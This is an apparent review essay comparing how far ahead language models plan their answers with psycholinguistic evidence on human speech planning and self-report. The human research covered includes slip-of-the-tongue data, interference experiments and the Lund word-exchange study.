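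The written reasoning matters most when each step depends on the last. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The accuracy of their probe for the answer stayed at 51%, or chance, until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 94%. Without reasoning, the model could do little better than guess on such tasks. On knowledge questions, the probe found an early signal, but the probe was less accurate than the model's own answers without reasoning. They call this signal a vague gist, though the probe may also have missed some of what the hidden states contained.

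Smaller models show the same division between tasks. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) translated Gemma-3-4B's hidden states directly into words. In about 90% of the fact-retrieval questions that the model went on to answer correctly, the answer was already the top word somewhere in the hidden states before the reasoning began. For correctly answered questions that require several steps, the share was 39% to 63%, and the model solved ordering puzzles only in the last written steps. Cox and colleagues' probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

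Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by corrupting one step of a correct solution and making the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. These results do not establish the paper's conclusion that the model ignores its reasoning on easy tasks, because the question and the earlier steps were still visible and the model could have redone the corrupted step. A model that recovers this way may still need to write out its working.

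In their MMLU results, the error rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, though both categories are mostly recall. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for rejecting a false statement about it in its own text. Similarly, Boppana and colleagues found that on the same MMLU questions, answers became readable later in smaller models than in the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. These results suggest that whether a model relies on its written reasoning depends largely on whether it can answer without it, and not simply on whether the question calls for recall or calculation.

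## How far ahead human speakers plan

Researchers can copy a model's hidden state from one sentence into another. They can't do this with a person, so psychologists have mostly inferred what speakers prepare from the slips they make, how long they take to start, where they look, and which other words interfere with their speech. These measures all estimate planning scope, the part of an utterance that a speaker has ready before starting to talk, and none of them relies on what speakers say about their own planning.

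### From an idea to speech

The encyclopedia article *Language Production* (Griffin, 2024) illustrates the standard account of speaking with the example of someone describing a drawing of bees stinging a man. The speaker first forms a message, which contains bees, a man and an act of stinging, and specifies who is stinging whom, but has no word order yet. In the next stage, grammatical encoding, the speaker chooses words (such as "man" or "guy") and a sentence structure that puts them in order. Speakers like to mention people first, so some will say "A man is being stung by bees". The speaker then retrieves the sounds of the words and turns them into movements of the mouth.

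Choosing a word and retrieving its sounds seem to be separate steps. People who mean "chair" sometimes say "couch", which is related in meaning, and sometimes "bear", which only sounds similar. An Italian speaker with the word for "pen" on the tip of the tongue usually knows that it is feminine, even though they can't recall its sounds. Psychologists use the term "lemma" for a mental entry that records that a word exists for a certain meaning and how it behaves grammatically, but not how it sounds.

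Because of this division, what a speaker must plan before choosing an article differs between languages. Wheeldon and Konopka (2023) point out in their review, *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production*, that Norwegians say "et rødt hus" (a red house) but "en rød bil" (a red car), because the article and the adjective both depend on the gender of the noun. To say "et" here, a speaker needs the lemma of the noun two words later but not its sounds, whereas an English speaker needs the first sound of the next word to say "an". A speaker may therefore have planned a word's lemma but not yet its sounds.

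### Why speech starts before the sentence is ready

*Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* (2014) reports that Dutch speakers produce 4.23 syllables per second in conversation but take about 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word. In that time they could say two and a half syllables, which is more than an average Dutch word. If they started to prepare each word only after finishing the last one, they would fall silent for over half a second between words, so fluent speech requires some planning ahead.

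Griffin reports a consensus that speakers rarely, if ever, prepare a whole sentence before they start talking. Doing so would avoid these gaps, but they would have to hold the sentence in memory while the listener waited. Production is incremental, meaning that each stage starts as soon as it has some material from the stage before. Someone saying "man" may already be selecting "bees". The timing often fails, and speakers hesitate or say "um" about once every 20 words in spontaneous speech.

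Psychologists disagree about what speakers must plan before they start a sentence. On one view, speakers begin with whichever word comes to mind first and build the sentence from there. *The Interplay of Relational and Non-relational Processes in Sentence Production* (2018) describes an experiment that supports this. Just before a picture appeared, the researchers used an unnoticed cue to draw viewers' eyes to where one of the characters would be. When the cue worked, people were more likely to start their sentence with that character. On the other view, speakers first work out a rough structure for the sentence, which determines the order in which they retrieve the words.

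### Slips of the tongue and intonation

Someone who means to say "filter cigarette" but begins with "sil..." has taken the "s" from the next word. That word must already have been active to affect the earlier one. In one respect this is better evidence than a successful probe on a language model, because it shows that the upcoming word changed what the speaker said.

In *How Far Do We Look Ahead While Speaking?*, Nooteboom (1995) measured how far ahead the sounds that speakers said too early came from. In 1,057 Dutch and German errors, the sound came from the next word in half and from further away in 35%. The proportions were similar in a collection of English errors. Whole words and parts of words came from further ahead, more than one word away in 59% of 147 errors. A speaker who says "the knife with the salami" instead of "the salami with the knife" has said "knife" three words early.

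The longer distances for words fit the standard account, in which speakers choose words before they retrieve sounds. But Nooteboom warns that these distances are hard to interpret. In one German slip, a speaker meant to say "Bis du es bei ihm abholt" (until you collect it from him) and said "Bis er es bei dir abholt". The two pronouns swapped places, and each took the grammatical case its new position required. Apparently speakers add case, endings and small words only after the swap. If so, "with the" may not yet have been in place when "knife" and "salami" swapped, and "knife" may have been the next item.

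Nooteboom's other evidence comes from a common Dutch intonation pattern, in which the pitch rises on a stressed word and then has to fall on a stressed word. If the fall comes on a later word, the speaker must have known at the rise that another stressed word was coming. In a corpus of 750 spontaneous utterances, 297 had this pattern and a later word that could carry the fall. The fall came more than one word after the rise in 22% of these, or about one in twelve of all the utterances, and the rest provide no evidence either way.

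Nooteboom concludes that speakers often plan three or four words in a row, including the one they are saying. The distances for sounds and intonation are estimates, converted from syllable counts at 1.8 syllables per word. Each distance is only a minimum, because a speaker whose slip of the tongue borrows from the next word may have planned further. But people may make more slips when they plan further ahead, in which case a collection of slips would exaggerate how far they usually plan.

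### The delay before the first word

If speakers prepare a longer stretch before they start, they should take longer to start. Smith and Wheeldon tested this in a 1999 study that Wheeldon and Konopka describe. Participants saw three objects in a row, some of them moving, and described the scene from left to right as quickly and fluently as they could. Some descriptions began with two nouns joined together, like "the dog and the hat move above the fork", and others began with just one, like "the dog moves above the hat and the fork".

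Speakers took 77 ms longer to start when the pair came first, which suggests that they prepared the first phrase before speaking. There would have been no difference if they had prepared only the first noun, or if they had prepared the whole sentence, since both versions were equally complex overall. The delay isn't just an effect of seeing two objects move together, because it disappears when people only list the objects' names.

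In English, the first phrase is usually also what the sentence is about, so either grammar or importance could explain the result. Japanese separates the two because its version of "the dog above the crab" starts with the words for "above the crab", which are not the main topic. Allum and Wheeldon lengthened this opening phrase and shortened the rest of the subject to match. Each extra noun in the opening phrase delayed speech by about 50 ms, so the speakers were preparing whatever the grammar put first.

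However, speakers also do some planning beyond the first phrase. Smith and Wheeldon's participants took 142 ms longer to start sentences with two clauses than sentences with one. They must have done some work on the second clause before speaking, although the delay can't show whether they had chosen its words or only its outline.

To find out which words speakers retrieve in advance, Allum and Wheeldon showed participants one of the objects for a second before the full picture appeared. Participants knew the object would be in the picture but not where. Seeing it early should help them start speaking sooner only if they need its name before they begin. For "the dog and the fork are blue", seeing either object early helped, though seeing the dog helped more. For "the fork above the dog is blue", only seeing the fork early helped. This method is closer to the interventions on models than simply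 measuring delay, because the researchers changed how ready one word was without changing the sentence.

### Where speakers look

People can recognise what is in a simple drawing within tenths of a second, without moving their eyes, but they still tend to look at each thing just before they name it. According to Griffin, someone describing the bee picture looks at the man for about a second before saying "A man", then at the bees for about a second while saying "is stung by". Each look lasts about as long as it would take to name the object on its own. This suggests that speakers retrieve nouns one at a time, shortly before they need them.

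In an eye-tracking study by Konopka that Wheeldon and Konopka report, people described pictures of events, such as a tiger scratching a photographer. For the first 400 ms, they looked back and forth between the two characters, favouring whichever one revealed more about the action. When asked what the tiger was doing, they kept looking at both until they began to speak, 1.2 seconds after the picture appeared. They probably worked out the whole event before saying "the tiger", but did not choose the word "photographer" until later.

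This fits a common assumption that speakers plan their message further ahead than their words. But Konopka (2025) notes in *Scope of Message Planning* that it is unclear how much of the message speakers usually work out first. Gaze is also an imperfect guide to planning, because people process some of what they see out of the corner of their eye and may start to prepare an object's name before they look at it. Many of the early studies also used the same sentence frame every time, such as "the hat and the tree", so speakers had little structure to plan and could name one object after another.

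### Interference from related words

Seeing the word "dog" makes people slower to name a picture of a cat, because the two words compete. Researchers can use this effect to test whether speakers have started to retrieve a later word before they begin a sentence. They present a word related to one that comes late in the sentence. If the speaker takes longer to start, they had probably already begun retrieving the later word.

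Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, summarise a study in which Meyer played words to Dutch speakers as they produced simple sentences such as "the arrow is next to the bag". A word related in meaning to either noun, such as "suitcase" for "bag", delayed the start of the sentence. A word that only sounded similar had an effect for the first noun but not for the second. When they started to speak, these people had apparently selected both nouns but retrieved the sounds of only the first. Results for sounds vary across experiments, and *Distinct Neural Processes for Memorizing Form and Meaning Within Sentences* (2019) cites some studies in which speakers prepared the sounds of a whole phrase and others in which they prepared much less.

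Interference can also show whether speakers plan words in the order they say them. Wheeldon and Konopka describe an experiment by Momma and Ferreira with sentences such as "The octopus below the spoon is boiling". The word "melt", which is related to the verb, delayed the start of the sentence, but "knife", which is related to "spoon", did not. Before they started speaking, the speakers had evidently begun to plan "boiling", the seventh word, but not "spoon", the fifth.

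Momma and colleagues explain this by the structure of the sentence. They propose that speakers must retrieve a verb before they plan its object, and the octopus resembles an object because it undergoes the boiling. "Below the spoon" is an addition that speakers can plan later. Verbs whose subject performs the action, such as "sleep", gave less consistent results. In an earlier German study of sentences like "the man empties the bucket", a related verb caused interference only when the verb came first. Whichever explanation is right, the octopus sentence makes it hard to define planning scope as a number of words, because speakers can skip a near word and prepare a distant one.

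Brain recordings are the closest human counterpart of probes, since they could in principle reveal a word before the speaker says it. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* (2016) used event-related potentials, the brain's average electrical responses to an event, to investigate how many words speakers plan ahead. The study concluded that the number is small. As with a probe, decoding a word from brain activity would not show that the activity helps to produce the word.

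### Practice and deadlines

These methods have produced estimates ranging from a single noun to more than a clause. In *Planning ahead*, Konopka (2011) suspected that much of this variation is real and tried to produce it within one experiment. 128 students described displays of three objects. Some of their sentences began with two related nouns, as in "The axe and the saw are above the cup", and others with two unrelated nouns, as in "the axe and the worm". If speakers retrieve both nouns before they start speaking, "axe" and "saw" should compete and delay the start of the sentence.

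Just before each of these sentences, the students described another display, using either the same sentence structure or a different one. Related nouns delayed them by 51 ms after the same structure, but by only 8 ms, which is within chance, after a different one. Using the structure once seems to have extended their planning from one noun to two.

This worked only when the first noun was easy to retrieve. In the first experiment, it had to be the more common word of the pair. In a second experiment with 96 students, it could be a rarer word if they had said it earlier in the session, and the delay was then 70 ms. Related nouns also caused a delay when the first noun was rare and unpractised and the structure was new; in the second experiment, this delay was 60 ms. Konopka had not predicted this result, but suggests that speakers who are struggling with a word may look further ahead for help.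 That is plausible, but it means that difficulty can sometimes widen planning scope as well as narrow it.

The results also seem to conflict with Smith and Wheeldon's, since without practice the students prepared only part of the first phrase. Wheeldon and Konopka answer that speakers can plan the structure of a phrase before retrieving all its words. A pair of nouns could then delay the start of speech even if the speaker hasn't yet retrieved the second noun.

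Time pressure has a much larger effect. Ferreira and Swets asked people to add two two-digit numbers, such as 21 and 26, and say the result. One group of 32 gave only the sum, a second said "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-seven". The third group could have started at once and calculated while saying "the answer is", but they worked out the entire sum before speaking. On problems that required no carrying, all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to start, and they took longer if either the tens or the ones were hard to add.

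In a second experiment, all 50 participants used the form "The answer is forty-seven", and a shrinking bar on the screen ended in a loud beep if they had not started speaking within two to four seconds. On the same kind of problem, they now started after 634 ms on average and still got 96% right. The sentence took 1.77 seconds to say, compared with 1.23 before, and they said "the answer is" more slowly when the sum was hard, so they were doing some of the calculation while talking. The phrase gave them time to compute, like the filler tokens that Wu, Morris and Levine studied in models. But even under this pressure, people started 26 ms later when the ones were hard to add, so they had done some work on the last part of the answer before speaking.

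Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can choose how far ahead to plan. But the two experiments differed in more than the deadline. In the first, the numbers vanished as soon as the participant began to speak, which was a good reason to finish the calculation first. In the second, they stayed on the screen. Also, nobody can retrieve the word "forty-seven" before working out that it is the answer, so the delays mainly show how much of the message people had settled, and provide less evidence about how they choose words for a message they already have.

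In conversation, people often start their turn about 200 ms after the previous speaker stops. That gap is too short to prepare even one word, so they must often begin planning while still listening. Wheeldon and Konopka say it remains poorly understood whether this time pressure also leads them to plan less of the sentence before they speak.

### Differences between speakers and languages

Swets, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning*, gave the same task to 30 speakers of English, 31 of German and 32 of French. Participants told a partner how to move pictures. In one display, they had to send "the four-legged cat" to a place below a train and a three-legged cat to a place above it. To say "four-legged" in time, they had to notice the second cat before they had finished with the first. The researchers measured how long people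 took to start, how often they paused, and how much of the time before speaking they spent looking at the last picture. When the display contained two similar objects, the averages were:

| | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before speaking | 2.9 s | 3.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Pauses per description | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Share of the time before speaking spent on the last picture | 21% | 21% | 18% |

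The French speakers started sooner and paused more often, so they apparently left more of the planning until they were talking. French grammar may explain part of this, because French speakers say the equivalent of "the cat with four legs" and can add the description after the noun. But it can't be the whole explanation, because English and German speakers, who can put the description before or after the noun, took longer to start when they put it after. Swets and colleagues suggest that having to choose between the two positions may itself encourage people to plan further ahead.

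The effects of individual differences varied by language. French speakers who did better on a test of mental speed started speaking sooner and spent less of their preparation time looking at the last picture. Speed made no clear difference in English or German. In an earlier study of English, speakers with better working memory had looked further ahead. This time the effect was in the same direction but too weak to count as a replication.

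The same person may also plan differently in two languages. Wheeldon and Konopka report that Dutch speakers who were fluent in English turned to the first character sooner when they described a picture in Dutch. In English, they spent longer taking in the whole event first. In their native language, they may have been more willing to start without a complete plan because they could count on finding the next word in time.

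Swets and colleagues think that how far ahead people plan depends on the language, the speaker and the situation together. They therefore warn against concluding that French speakers generally plan less than English speakers, and even a single language should not be expected to have a typical planning scope. Because there is no general human figure for a model to match, a comparison between people and language models needs the same kind of sentence, the same level of planning and similar time pressure for both.

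## What speakers can report about their own plans

Some planning shows up only as a delay of less than a tenth of a second before a speaker starts talking. Speakers probably can't notice such a delay, let alone describe what happened during it. They can say much more about plans that take minutes, such as how to begin a story or which difficult word to avoid. Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about how far to believe these reports.

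### Thinking aloud and interviews

In a think-aloud study, people say their thoughts aloud while doing a task. They can't do this while talking about something else, so researchers who study speech have them think aloud while preparing to speak. Guará-Tavares (2016), in *Learners' processes during pre-task planning and Working Memory Capacity*, gave 25 learners of English at a Brazilian university ten minutes to prepare a story based on a set of pictures. They thought aloud as they prepared, then told the story and answered questions about what they had done.

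The learners mostly organised their ideas, rehearsed, searched for words and checked what they had prepared. The study's categories also included ways to make do without a missing word. A learner who doesn't know "peas" might use "beans" instead, and one who can't say that a man isn't brave might say that he never argues with his wife. A listener can partly check these reports, because a learner who claims to have chosen "beans" should then say it.

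Learners with better working memory reported more strategies for managing the task, such as organising and checking. They may have planned differently, but thinking aloud also takes attention, and they may have had more left to describe what they did.

Interviewing speakers afterwards doesn't disturb their preparation, but it relies on their memory. Guará-Tavares describes interviews by Lourdes Ortega in which learners often mentioned writing, outlining, translating and rehearsing. Researchers in Macao interviewed university students who had planned and told a story in a second language, and compared their answers with how well they had spoken. Students who spoke well tended to describe specific, limited plans for what to say, while those who did worse more often described trying to do too much or worrying about grammar.

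This link with performance suggests that the answers contain some information about planning. But the link could also arise if the weaker speakers had heard themselves struggle and concluded that they had attempted too much.

What speakers say they were trying to do may not match what they do. Eight students in Hong Kong gave interviews after speaking about a familiar and an unfamiliar topic. Most said they had mainly tried to be accurate, which conflicts with what measurements of learners' speech generally show. They may still have been right about their intentions, since an aim can make little difference to the result.

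### Interrupting people at random

Writers may have to remember several minutes of thought in an interview, but only the last few seconds when they are interrupted. Ronald Kellogg, a psychologist who began studying writing this way in the 1980s, had people write while tones sounded at unpredictable moments. At each tone, writers responded as quickly as possible, then categorized what they had been doing, such as planning ideas, putting them into sentences or revising. Kellogg also used the response times to measure how hard they were concentrating, because people react more slowly when they are concentrating hard.

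Writers who outlined first reported spending more of their drafting time putting ideas into sentences, as we would expect if their reports were roughly accurate. But the categories are coarse, so a writer choosing a word to suit the end of the sentence could have called that either planning or sentence writing.

In Russell Hurlburt's method, descriptive experience sampling, participants describe their experience without being given categories to choose from. They carry a beeper that goes off at random several times a day, and they note what they were experiencing just before each beep. An interviewer goes through the notes with them within a day. In a study of 30 students, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) found inner speech in about a quarter of the samples, but some students reported none.

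Participants also described definite thoughts that came without words or images. One woman was wondering whether a friend would arrive in his car or his pickup truck, but she reported no inner voice and no picture of either vehicle. If such reports are right, people can have a thought specific enough for a sentence before they have any of its words, which would fit the standard account, in which the message comes first.

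These reports are difficult to check because nobody else can observe the experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who debated the method with Hurlburt in a book, doubts that people reliably describe even their current experience. Very few beeps will fall in the half-second before someone speaks, so the method also provides little evidence about how people plan their sentences.

### Wrong explanations for one's own words

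The best-known case against trusting self-reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them.

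Another of their experiments is closer to speech production. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make students think of Tide. Across several target words, such pairs raised the average share of students who gave the target from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had named Tide, students said, for example, that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, although they could still remember them.

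Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own behaviour usually infer a plausible cause from general knowledge, as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual cause. Their evidence was that people who had only read about a situation named much the same influences as people who had been in it. If they are right, such explanations don't rely on any special access to one's own mind.

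The detergent experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. If 10% of students give the target word without learning the word pair and 20% give it after learning the pair, about half of the second group's target answers would have been given anyway. So a student who said they named Tide because of their mother may have been right. The experiment shows that the pairs influenced some answers without the students noticing, but not which ones.

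Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's accounts of what causes their behavior, but accepted that people know what they are attending to and know their own plans better than observers do. On their view, a speaker may well know that they are about to say "Tide" without knowing why that brand came to mind.

### Which reports to trust

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that many of the failures came from asking the wrong questions. In their account, people can report the information they are attending to, which short-term memory holds briefly, but not a process that never brings any information to their attention. If shoppers never thought about the position of the stockings, they could only guess when asked for their reasons.

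Ericsson and Simon also thought the instructions matter. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in their head can say the intermediate numbers as they come up. Someone who solves a visual puzzle has to put images into words, which takes longer but shouldn't change the solution. Asking people to explain each step could change it, because it makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored. Ericsson and Simon trusted people who voiced or described their current thoughts, and people who reported immediately after a task lasting a few seconds, but they were much more sceptical of explanations.

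Later evidence supports part of this. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud barely affected how well people did a task, though it tended to slow them down. Asking people for explanations, however, did change their performance. Even when thinking aloud leaves the task largely undisturbed, people may still leave out or misdescribe much of what they thought.

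This account implies that speakers can report a deliberate decision to avoid a difficult word, but not how the first sound of "accountant" made them say "an". Most of the planning that psychologists measure in milliseconds should be impossible to report, so a speaker's not mentioning it is no evidence that it didn't happen.

### A word on the tip of the tongue

Speakers sometimes get stuck on a word long enough to describe it. Roger Brown and David McNeill (1966) brought this about by reading definitions of rare words to 56 students. The definition of "sextant", for example, described an instrument sailors use to measure the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. Students who felt they were about to recall the word wrote down what they could about it before hearing the answer.

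Their guesses of the first letter were right 57% of the time, and they got the number of syllables right in about 60% of cases. The wrong words that came to mind often sounded like the right one. For "sampan", a small Chinese boat, they included "Saipan" and "sarong".

The result for first letters is more impressive than the one for length, because many words have two or three syllables, so a guess at the length will often be right. The definition may also have led to some correct guesses by suggesting what sort of word to expect. In a study of Italian speakers, Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997) found that people with a noun on the tip of their tongue got its grammatical gender right 84% of the time, compared with 53% for people who didn't know the word. Both had seen the same definition, so the difference most likely came from the word they were trying to recall.

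I think this is the best evidence that people can report something about a word before they say it. Their reports are often accurate and seem to depend on the word itself, and other people given the same definition do worse. But the situation is unusual because the speaker has stopped talking and is concentrating on one word. In fluent speech, people retrieve a word in well under a second and have little chance to notice its first letter separately.

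### Saying one word and hearing another

Speakers might know little about how they plan but still know what they have just said. Lind, Hall and colleagues tested this at Lund University in Sweden by changing what people heard themselves say (*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, 2014). The 78 participants in their analysis did a 250-word Stroop test, which took about ten minutes. They saw colour words in coloured type and had to name the colour of the type, so if "green" appeared in grey, the correct answer was "grey".

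Participants wore headphones that blocked most outside sound and played their own voice back slightly louder than normal. An experimenter in a hidden room recorded them saying "grå" (grey) or "grön" (green), which sound similar in Swedish. Later, when they said one of these words, the software muted it and played the recording of the other. So a participant who correctly said "grey" heard their own voice say "green", the word on the screen.

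The researchers planned four such exchanges for each person. The question "What did you say?" appeared on the screen after each exchange and after four ordinary answers. After the ordinary answers, people repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time.

In an interview after the test, the researchers first asked general questions, such as whether anything had seemed strange. They then revealed the trick and asked whether the participant had noticed it. They counted even vague confusion as a possible detection. Once someone had detected an exchange, the researchers excluded all of that person's later exchanges, because the person would now be listening for them. This left 155 exchanges. The researchers had decided in advance that the inserted word should start 5 to 20 ms after the spoken one, and timing did make a difference:

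| | Well timed | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges analysed | 92 | 63 |
| Detected, including vague suspicions | 32% | 56% |
| Detected with certainty | 4% | 24% |

People missed 91 exchanges in all, and reacted to them in different ways:

| Reaction to an undetected exchange | Number |
|---|---|
| Answered the question with the inserted word | 35 |
| Corrected themselves, either at once or in their answer | 15 |
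| Answered with the word they had really said, but later described this as a correction | 27 |
| Answered with the word they had really said, with no clear sign of what they believed | 14 |

Lind and colleagues take the first three reactions as evidence that people believed they had said the inserted word. These reactions make up 85% of all undetected exchanges and 90% of those that were well timed.

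The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others. People reported the wrong word in only 35 of the 91. The 27 corrections that people described later come from the interview, in which they had to remember what they had thought about single words several minutes earlier. Ericsson and Simon's account gives reason for caution about such reports. If we don't count those 27 cases as clearly accepted, the share falls from 85% to 55%.

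Most participants detected an exchange at some point. Each person could contribute only one detection to the analysis, so the 64 detections must have come from 64 of the 78 participants. Many of them had missed an earlier exchange, and some had only a vague suspicion.

### Comparing or inferring

Lind and colleagues see the experiment as a test of two accounts of how speakers know what they are saying. According to comparator models, which dominate the field, a speaker starts with a definite message and checks the words against it. The check may begin before the person speaks and continue as they feel their mouth move and hear their voice. Someone who says "grey" but hears "green" should therefore notice that the word they heard came from somewhere else.

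According to inferential models, speakers often start with a less definite idea. They then work out what they have said, and partly what they meant, from the available evidence, including the sound of their own voice. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that several candidate utterances compete until one wins. On this view, people often learn exactly what they are saying as they say it. They can still rehearse a sentence or correct a mistake, but they use the whole situation to decide what counts as a mistake.

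Many participants who had said "grey" believed they had said "green", even though they could feel their mouths move, hear some of their real voice through the bones of the head and remember the colour on the screen. This is a problem for any model in which speakers reliably notice when the word they hear differs from the word they said.

But the results don't show that people inferred what they had *meant* to say. A participant who hears "green" and says "no, grey" has compared the word they heard with the right one and found a difference, as a comparator model would predict after a real slip. In 42 of the 77 exchanges that people accepted, they corrected themselves to the right colour, so they still knew which word they should have said even though they were wrong about which word they had said.

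This doesn't prove that they remembered an intention either, since they could have remembered the colour on the screen. Lind and colleagues did not ask people what they had intended, because the instructions had already determined that and both accounts predict the same answer.

Lind and colleagues also accept that the speech system has information about upcoming speech that a listener lacks. Auditory areas of the brain respond less when a person speaks than when that person hears a recording of the same words, which suggests that the brain predicts the sound. In one experiment, the difference shrank when people produced faster and more complex sequences of vowels. Lind and colleagues argue that the brain may predict how an utterance will sound without specifying its full meaning.

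Evidence from typing also suggests that the processes that control an action can have information that people's reports don't reflect. Logan and Crump secretly corrected some of the errors that skilled typists made and inserted new ones. In their reports, the typists tended to go by what was on the screen, taking credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors. But they slowed down after their real errors and not after the inserted ones.

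### The dispute over the Lund experiment

In 2015, speech researchers at University College London published a critique, and the Lund team replied. The critics calculated that people had detected about 73% of the exchanges. We get this figure by including the 129 exchanges that came after someone's first detection and counting only the 77 clearly accepted ones as undetected. The critics argued that if people notice so often, hearing their own voice can't be their main way of knowing what they have said.

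The Lund team answered that people who have discovered the trick will listen for it, so their later performance shows how well they can monitor their speech when they try, not how they normally monitor it. This seems a good reason to exclude those exchanges. The team also reported that people detected 38% of the first exchanges, which doesn't depend on the exclusions. That is far below 73%, but a large minority still noticed something without any warning.

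The critics also questioned whether the recording worked as feedback from the person's own voice. People hear themselves partly through bone, so a recording of their voice sounds different to them, and participants could still feel and faintly hear the word they were actually saying. The recording may just have distracted them. Another person's voice might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

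The Lund team replied that if a stranger's voice worked equally well, this would fit the inferential account, which predicts that people will accept any voice that is plausible enough in the situation. This is a fair defence of their theory, but it makes the experiment harder to interpret, because people might then just be confusing two words they hear at the same moment.

A third objection concerns the Stroop test. People read the written word automatically and have to stop themselves from saying it. The inserted word was always the written one, so they heard the mistake they were trying to avoid, and the effort of avoiding it may have left them less attention for monitoring their speech.

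The Lund team argued that candidate words compete in all speech, and that the Stroop test makes self-monitoring unusually easy. Each item has a correct answer, people can remember it from the screen, and they made errors on only about 2% of items. That should help them know what they ought to have said, but it helps less with knowing what they did say, because someone who has been suppressing "green" has good reason to believe it slipped out. I find this the strongest of the three objections.

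### Later experiments on the speaker's voice

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the word exchange. Much of the follow-up work has changed how people's voices sound to them rather than which words they hear. In *Speaking with an alien voice*, Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues (2020) asked Dutch speakers to hold a vowel while the pitch in their headphones briefly jumped up or down. People usually shift their own pitch the other way, which suggests that they treat the sound as their own voice. The speakers did this even when the whole voice was five semitones too high and no longer sounded like them.

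This measure avoids the problems of interviews, since speakers don't have to describe or remember anything. But we may learn little about what speakers believe from an automatic adjustment. Franken and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between automatic measures and people's explicit judgements of whether they felt in control.

In later experiments, some of the same researchers asked people whether the voice in their headphones was higher or lower than their real one. After people produced a series of vowels with the feedback shifted up or down, their estimates of their own pitch moved in the same direction. The effect disappeared within about 30 vowels. The researchers didn't find it in people who had only listened to shifted recordings of themselves, so it seems to depend on speaking.

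Franken and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues that partly supplies the control missing from the Lund study. People spoke a word while hearing a stranger say the same word, and they sometimes accepted the stranger's voice as their own. But because the words matched, the experiment can't show whether a stranger's voice would mislead people about which word they had said.

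People can even feel responsible for speech when they have said nothing. Banakou and Slater (2017), in *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking*, describe earlier work in which participants saw a virtual body from a first-person perspective, and it moved as they moved. When the body spoke, the silent participants could feel as if they had spoken. The feeling of having said something is therefore not a reliable sign that the person planned to say it.

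### Catching an error before saying it

If speakers can monitor words before they say them, they have some access to their plans. In *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) argues that they do this with the system they use to understand speech, which they apply to inner speech as well as to their audible voice. On a rival account, speakers detect errors internally through conflict during word production. Both accounts allow speakers to detect errors before a word is audible, but Lind's results call this early detection into question.

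One argument for internal monitoring is that speakers sometimes stop within 350 ms of starting an error, which seemed too fast for them to have heard and understood it first. Lind (2014), in *Semantic Self-monitoring in Speech*, tested this by telling people that they would sometimes hear themselves say the wrong word and should then stop as quickly as possible. More than half of the interruptions came within 350 ms, and a few came within 100 ms. Since people had actually said the right word, they must have been reacting to what they heard.

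Lind's participants were waiting for a wrong word and only had to stop. Ordinary speakers may need more time, because they also have to prepare a correction. *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* (2008) analysed 448 corrections and concluded that speakers stop when they are ready to produce the correction, not when they notice the problem. A speaker who stops after 350 ms would then have noticed the error well before that. The speed of Lind's participants shows that hearing can explain some quick interruptions, but it doesn't remove the need for internal monitoring in ordinary speech.

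### From one word to free speech

Barbara Davis, who studies speech production at the University of Texas, praised the Lund experiment in Scientific American's *You Don't Know What You're Saying* but thought naming a colour was very different from fluent conversation. She pointed out that adults who lose their hearing can speak normally for a long time. Lind agreed that people can speak without hearing themselves, but thought those who can hear probably rely on hearing their own words, more than on anything else, to determine what they mean.

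The Stroop experiment shows only that, under favourable conditions, people can be wrong about a single word they have just said. It can't show how far ahead speakers plan, or whether they know how a sentence will end when they begin it, because people taking a Stroop test don't choose a message, decide on a sentence structure or use one word to lead up to another.

Lind and colleagues say they don't know how far the result applies to everyday speech. But they expect people to accept inserted words there too, because conversation allows many plausible answers and nobody tells the speaker which one is correct. They imagine a dinner guest who accepts a second helping of dessert but hears themselves refuse it. Whether the guest believes they refused might depend on how the others at the table react.

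I think the opposite prediction is just as reasonable. The guest has a reason for saying yes, and hearing "no" would conflict with it. Participants in the Stroop test had no such reason to care whether a word was grey or green. A word inserted into a longer sentence would also have to fit the words around it, which would make many exchanges easier to notice.

Testing this in conversation is difficult because the experimenter has to predict what someone will say and have a recording of another word ready. Lind and colleagues suggest guessing what people will say and accepting that most attempts will fail. They also propose swapping words that are close in sound and meaning, such as the Swedish "häst" (horse) and "hingst" (stallion).

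To learn about intentions, researchers would have to let speakers choose their own word, replace it with another in the speech they hear, and then ask what they had *meant* to say. If people named the inserted word and gave reasons for choosing it, that would be much better evidence that they infer their intentions from what they hear. A comparable test is easier to run on a language model, because an experimenter can write a word into the model's reply and ask whether the model meant to say it.

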